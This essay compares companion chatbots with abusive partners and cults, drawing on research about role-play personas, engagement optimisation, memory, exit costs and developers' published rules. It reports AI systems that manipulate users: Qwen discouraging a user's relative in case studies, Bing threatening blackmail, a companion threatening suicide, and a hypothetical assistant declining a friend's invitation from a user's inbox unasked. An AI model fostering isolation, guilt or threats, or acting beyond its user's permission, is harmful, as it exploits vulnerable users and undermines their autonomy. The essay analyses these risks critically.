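Breaching the Washington State Legislature's bill counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. Carroll and colleagues report that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but that courts still treat it as key evidence. Suppose a company compared two versions of a companion chatbot, saw that teenagers using one of them mentioned their friends less each week, and released that version because they also came back more often. Nobody at the company would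 have written an isolating line, but people who had seen the figures would have chosen to release that version.

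## Where the comparison fails: goals, memory, fear and exit

A chatbot differs from an abusive partner in four ways. It may have no motive of its own, although staff who release it because teenagers keep coming back to it do have one. It can't hit anyone, it may retain nothing of a conversation once it ends, and a user can delete it in seconds. Some of these differences seriously weaken the comparison, and others matter less than they first seem to.

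### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that we shouldn't take a chatbot's talk of love or fear literally. To turn a language model into a chatbot, a developer puts a description of a character at the start of the conversation, and the model continues the dialogue as that character might. The user's messages add to the description, so the character can change as the conversation goes on. Love triangles are common in fiction, and a conversation that resembles one can lead the model to play the rejected lover. The early Bing chatbot fit this pattern when it told Kevin Roose that he didn't love his spouse.

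On this account, no jealous person is playing the role. Shanahan and colleagues write that "it is role-play all the way down", and illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot never settles on one and only gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object. A companion that objects to a user's sister may likewise have no settled grievance. If the user regenerated the reply ten times, three replies might make different complaints and the other seven might wish her a good evening.

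That paper dealt mainly with models that had learned only to predict text, and it left open whether its account would hold after reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to finished assistants, arguing that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is humanlike behaviour that training seems unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, and some of these outbursts seem to coincide with worse work. By the same reasoning, a companion chatbot could tell a user it misses her even if training never rewarded it for keeping her.

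So a jealous message is weak evidence that training taught the chatbot a strategy. But an optimizer can favour one character over another even if the chatbot has no wishes. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a hypothetical model, trained to maximise engagement, that keeps a repertoire of personas, constantly estimates how likely the user is to be getting bored, and switches personas when the estimate gets too high. The whole system would behave as if it aimed to keep the user, even if no persona had that aim. If a possessive persona were the best at keeping lonely users engaged, those users would tend to end up with it.

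Training may also change the character in ways nobody rewarded. Researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then talked about harming people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that training on a reply makes the model behave more like the sort of character who would give it. If the same holds for companions, rewarding guilt-inducing goodbyes could also make a chatbot more jealous or secretive. The wider change did not appear in the coding experiments when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then a sign of obedience rather than malice. For the same reason, it might be safer to reward clinginess only when users have asked for a clingy character. This extrapolates from code to companionship, but an experiment could test it.

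A chatbot's message can therefore be role play and also be behaviour that training favoured. Being role play doesn't make the message harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending real money would get little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. The same is true of someone who has broken with a friend.

The role-play account does help in judging what chatbots say about themselves. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) observes that when a chatbot answers factual questions, playing a helpful assistant differs little from being one, but that a professed desire for self-preservation is "mere" role play. By that standard, a chatbot's sensible suggestion to ring a sister is as useful as the same suggestion from a person, but its claim "I'd be lost without you" gives the user no reason to stay.

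### Campaigns without memory

An abusive partner has months or years, and he remembers which friend he has already driven off and what he said about the next one. A language model can't remember past conversations by itself. Its parameters stay fixed after training and it responds only to the text it is given, so a new conversation contains nothing from last night's unless something adds it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT also cuts down very long conversations and that users may not know which parts it can still see.

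Users can be distressed when a chatbot forgets. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots. One member had a deep conversation with a chatbot called Lior, and by the next day a fault had wiped almost all of it. "He has no memory left," the member wrote.

A chatbot can be consistent without remembering anything. Suppose it has a 5% chance of criticising a relative in any conversation that mentions one, and a user has one such conversation a day. In a year she will read about 18 critical remarks, and the chance that she reads none is below one in 100 million. The chatbot has no record of these remarks, but she remembers them, and they may seem to her like a settled opinion. However, a chatbot that follows a fixed policy and keeps no record can't build on a lie it told last month, or stop criticising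 a relative once that relative no longer calls.

Apps can supply some of the missing record by saving notes about the user, including the sister's name and what they quarrelled about, and adding them to the text the model reads next time. A single conversation can also last long enough to do harm. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, write that some last for days, while safety tests often use short simulated ones. They ran 300 simulations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user worried about an event at work and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had told the chatbot which attitude to take, from paranoid to inquisitive, so the result shows how suspicion can build up but not how often it does.

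*The Assistant Axis* includes two conversations that became isolating even though the model had no memory of earlier ones. In both, a person or another AI model imitated a vulnerable user. When the first user mentioned a worried relative, Qwen 3 replied that "she can't see what you see". The second user confided a traumatic experience and later vowed never to talk to anyone else. Qwen promised to be there for ever and added, "I will never ask you to change that." *The Assistant Axis* presents these as case studies, so they show only that a long conversation can go this way.

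Yao imagines a milder kind of persistence, in which an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report and the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. She gives in, though the chatbot has no plan beyond getting the report done. In a conversation about a friend's party, the same habit could wear down someone who had meant to go.

Users do much of the remembering themselves. Members of the Reddit forum advise one another to have a companion describe its own style, save the description, and paste it into the chatbot's standing instructions whenever the personality slips. They call this "voice DNA". Others correct the companion when it sounds like "a default bot". This gives users a kind of control over the companion that abused women don't have over their partners. The effort is also an investment in the relationship, which in Rusbult's model makes leaving harder.

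The company can keep past conversations and compare return rates over a month even if the chatbot retains nothing from the day before. It can also contact users first. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes the law researcher Claire Boine, who downloaded Replika and two minutes later received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" If anything resembles a campaign lasting months, it is the company's combined use of data, notifications and product tests.

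### No violence, and mostly warmth

Terri Friesen's partner came after her with other men and guns. A chatbot cannot do that, lock a door or wait outside a workplace. Chatbot use lacks almost all of the direct coercion in Stark's account of abuse, and no reply to this objection makes up for that difference.

The dependence equation shows how much fear can add to dependence. In the earlier example, driving away a woman's friends raised her dependence to 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. If her partner would also hunt her down for leaving, her alternatives might be worth −5 instead of 1, which would raise her dependence to 3 − (−5) + 2 = 10, although she is no happier with him. A chatbot can't make a user's alternatives dangerous, though it can make them seem worse.

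Chatbots sometimes write threats. The early Bing chatbot reportedly threatened a user with blackmail, and one of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study threatened suicide. Shanahan and colleagues warned that threats from a role-playing chatbot could have real consequences once it could send email or access a bank account, and assistants can now use such tools. An assistant with access to a user's inbox could turn down a friend's invitation without asking the user. That would resemble a partner intercepting messages, which is harmful but far short of physical violence.

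Another difference is that most companions are affectionate nearly all the time, while Dutton and Painter's theory of traumatic bonding requires cruelty that alternates with affection. There are partial parallels. Scientific American reports that companion apps add random delays before replies, creating the kind of unpredictable reward that keeps people hooked. Companies also take companions away and bring them back. One forum member who lost access for a week said it felt as if her heart had been "ripped" from her chest, and counted the day the companion returned among the five best of her life. Relief after a loss is part of the theory, but the companion hadn't been cruel, and the post can't show that the interruption strengthened the attachment.

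Steady warmth can still draw someone away from other people. Dohnány and colleagues note that talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and doesn't require the user to consider anyone else's needs. They suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer it, and so lose chances to check their beliefs against other people's. This substitution resembles a group's love bombing more than a violent marriage. Even that comparison is limited, because a group soon expects a new recruit to give up her weekends, while a companion chatbot requires very little of its user.

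### What it costs to leave

Companion apps often have a free version, and subscriptions tend to cost $10 to $20 a month. A user who quits keeps her home, her wages and her children. She may not have to quit, because she can give the companion new instructions or start a new conversation, options that victims of abuse don't have.

Leaving can bring grief, though. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user whom Scientific American calls Mike lost Anne, a companion he had created. "My heart is broken," he told Jaime Banks, a communications researcher. Dozens of users contacted Banks after she posted on their forum, and many described deep grief. The people she talked to knew that their companions weren't real people, but said their feelings were real.

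Grief is evidence of attachment, and people also grieve for friends who treated them well. Banks studied volunteers, so her study probably misses users who weren't upset and switched to another app. Mike hadn't been trying to leave. An abusive partner tries to prevent a separation, whereas Soulmate's closure forced one on users who wanted to stay. About a sixth of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed were about coping with model updates and loss. For these users, the danger is that a company can change or remove the companion at any time.

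How hard it is to quit depends heavily on a person's alternatives. Rose Guingrich, who studies companion chatbots, asks about heavy users, "What are these individuals' alternatives and how accessible are those alternatives?" Emerson also tied dependence to the alternatives a person has. Someone with plenty of friends might miss the app for an evening. A housebound person with no visitors might lose her only daily conversation, even if the chatbot had done nothing to keep visitors away.

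### One system and millions of users

An abusive partner wants a particular woman, for her company, her housework or the feeling of owning her. A chatbot talks to millions of people at once and loses nothing if one of them stops writing, so possessiveness would serve no obvious purpose. One forum member wore rings for two chatbot companions, Michael and Eric, while few possessive husbands would accept a second partner.

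However, not needing someone is a source of power. Suppose a company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. A single user provides a millionth of its subscription income, but its chatbot may provide most of her conversation. In Emerson's terms, the company has a lot of power over her and she has almost none over it. High-demand groups are in a similar position with their recruits. The Unification Church could lose nine out of ten workshop guests and still gain members. Training doesn't depend on any particular user either, because it responds to averages across all of them.

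The objection is right that the company has no reason to demand loyalty. It gains from a user's time, and it loses out to her friends only when they take up time she would have spent on the app. A controlling man may be furious about a five-minute call to a grandmother, but the call would barely change an engagement reward. A chatbot's incentive to isolate users is therefore weaker than a jealous partner's, and it is strongest when friends and the app compete for the same evenings.

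### Rules that favour outside ties

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules telling their models to encourage users' ties with other people, whereas abusive men publish no such rules for themselves.

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, says that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without trying to form emotional bonds. It also opposes giving the assistant an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. The *Model Spec* rules out using OpenAI's models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The rules for teenagers now include encouraging offline relationships, according to techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*.

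Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI also trained ChatGPT, in an October 2025 update, to recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and then encourage contact with real people and professional help. OpenAI said the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, based on its own evaluations and clinicians' reviews.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists "fostering isolation" among the things people often see as corrosive, alongside flattery and manipulation. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. In a separate post on emotional conversations, Anthropic says it wants to avoid AIs that exploit users' emotions for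 engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives. So a leading developer takes the possibility of unplanned exploitation seriously.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow its rules. The phrase "non-beneficial" also leaves the company to judge which hours of use are good for users. Claude models encouraged attachment less than the others in the CoMPASS tests, which would fit with the rules working, but many other differences between companies could explain that result. The rules also don't bind the makers of other companion apps.

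Developers can write rules for a chatbot, and they can also adjust the model directly. *The Assistant Axis* describes replaying the troubling conversations while keeping the model's internal activity within the assistant's normal range. Given the same user messages, Qwen still offered sympathy but now suggested connecting with other people. The method also cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts told models to play harmful characters, with no loss on tests of ability. There is no such adjustment for a controlling husband, and a company that can make one for all its chatbot's users at once has less excuse for leaving an isolating chatbot as it is.

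### Users who say it helps

Many people who use companions are glad of them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts.

| What posts reported | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Clear overall benefit to the user's life | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
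| Clear overall harm | 3.0% |

One member with borderline personality disorder found talking to people exhausting, because every glance seemed to hide an insult. Conversations with a chatbot companion called Solin were restful. Instead of displacing human ties, they gave the member energy, which went into "talking more to my human friends".

The forum exists to support such relationships, and its top-ranked posts are the ones members liked best, so the ratio of benefit to harm among all users could be very different. A second AI model agreed only moderately with the first one's classifications. Users can also be satisfied while becoming more dependent, as can happen early in an abusive relationship. But critics who count every complaint as evidence of harm can't also count every compliment as evidence of control, a mistake familiar from the dispute over brainwashing. Researchers can check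 some positive reports, such as a user's claim that she sees her friends more often.

A chatbot can also help someone who is being isolated by a person. The woman in the Swedish study who told family counsellors about the violence with her partner in the room could have told a chatbot about it alone at night. It might have called the violence abuse and given her a helpline number. Even a one-sided verdict from Claude will sometimes be the first outside opinion a victim has had in years. But a partner who checks her phone may find the conversation.

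### Whether the comparison trivialises abuse

A survivor might reasonably find the comparison insulting. People in abusive relationships live in fear, and some of them die. Putting a notification that presses a user to come back in the same category as a man with a gun trivializes his conduct. People who get used to hearing "coercive control" applied to phone apps may also take it less seriously when a woman tells the police that her partner hides the car keys.

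This is a good reason not to call a chatbot an abuser. Boine is more careful, and says that companions do things that "would be considered abusive in a human-to-human relationship", which describes their behaviour without denying the differences. Scientific American reports that in a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, some users said their Replika had behaved like an abusive partner, and some felt guilty that they couldn't give it the attention it seemed to want.

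Jones, Schechter and Stark applied Biderman's work on prisoners of war to abusive marriages. Although homes differ from prison camps, the comparison drew attention to isolation and petty rules, which people had overlooked while focusing on physical injuries. A comparison with chatbots can be useful in the same way if it leads researchers to ask contented users how often they see their friends, but it becomes misleading when it ignores the role of fear in abuse.

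| Feature | Abusive partner | High-demand group | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wants to keep or control this person, with or without a long-term plan | Wants committed members, though some rules isolate by accident | May only be playing a character, but training and testing can favour keeping users |
| Memory | Remembers friends, quarrels and lies | Members and rules carry practices on | Little by itself; saved notes, users and company data add some |
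| Force | Often violence, threats or stalking | Mostly social pressure, sometimes violence | None of its own |
| Treatment | Often affection mixed with cruelty | Often a warm welcome, then demands | Mostly steady warmth |
| Cost of leaving | Can include safety, home, money and children | Can include friends, faith, home and work | Little money and no physical danger, but sometimes grief |
| Need for this person | Usually strong | Weak for any one recruit | None for the system, tiny for the company |
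| Effect on outside ties | Often attacks them | Often replaces or restricts them | Can replace them, sometimes disparages them, sometimes encourages them |
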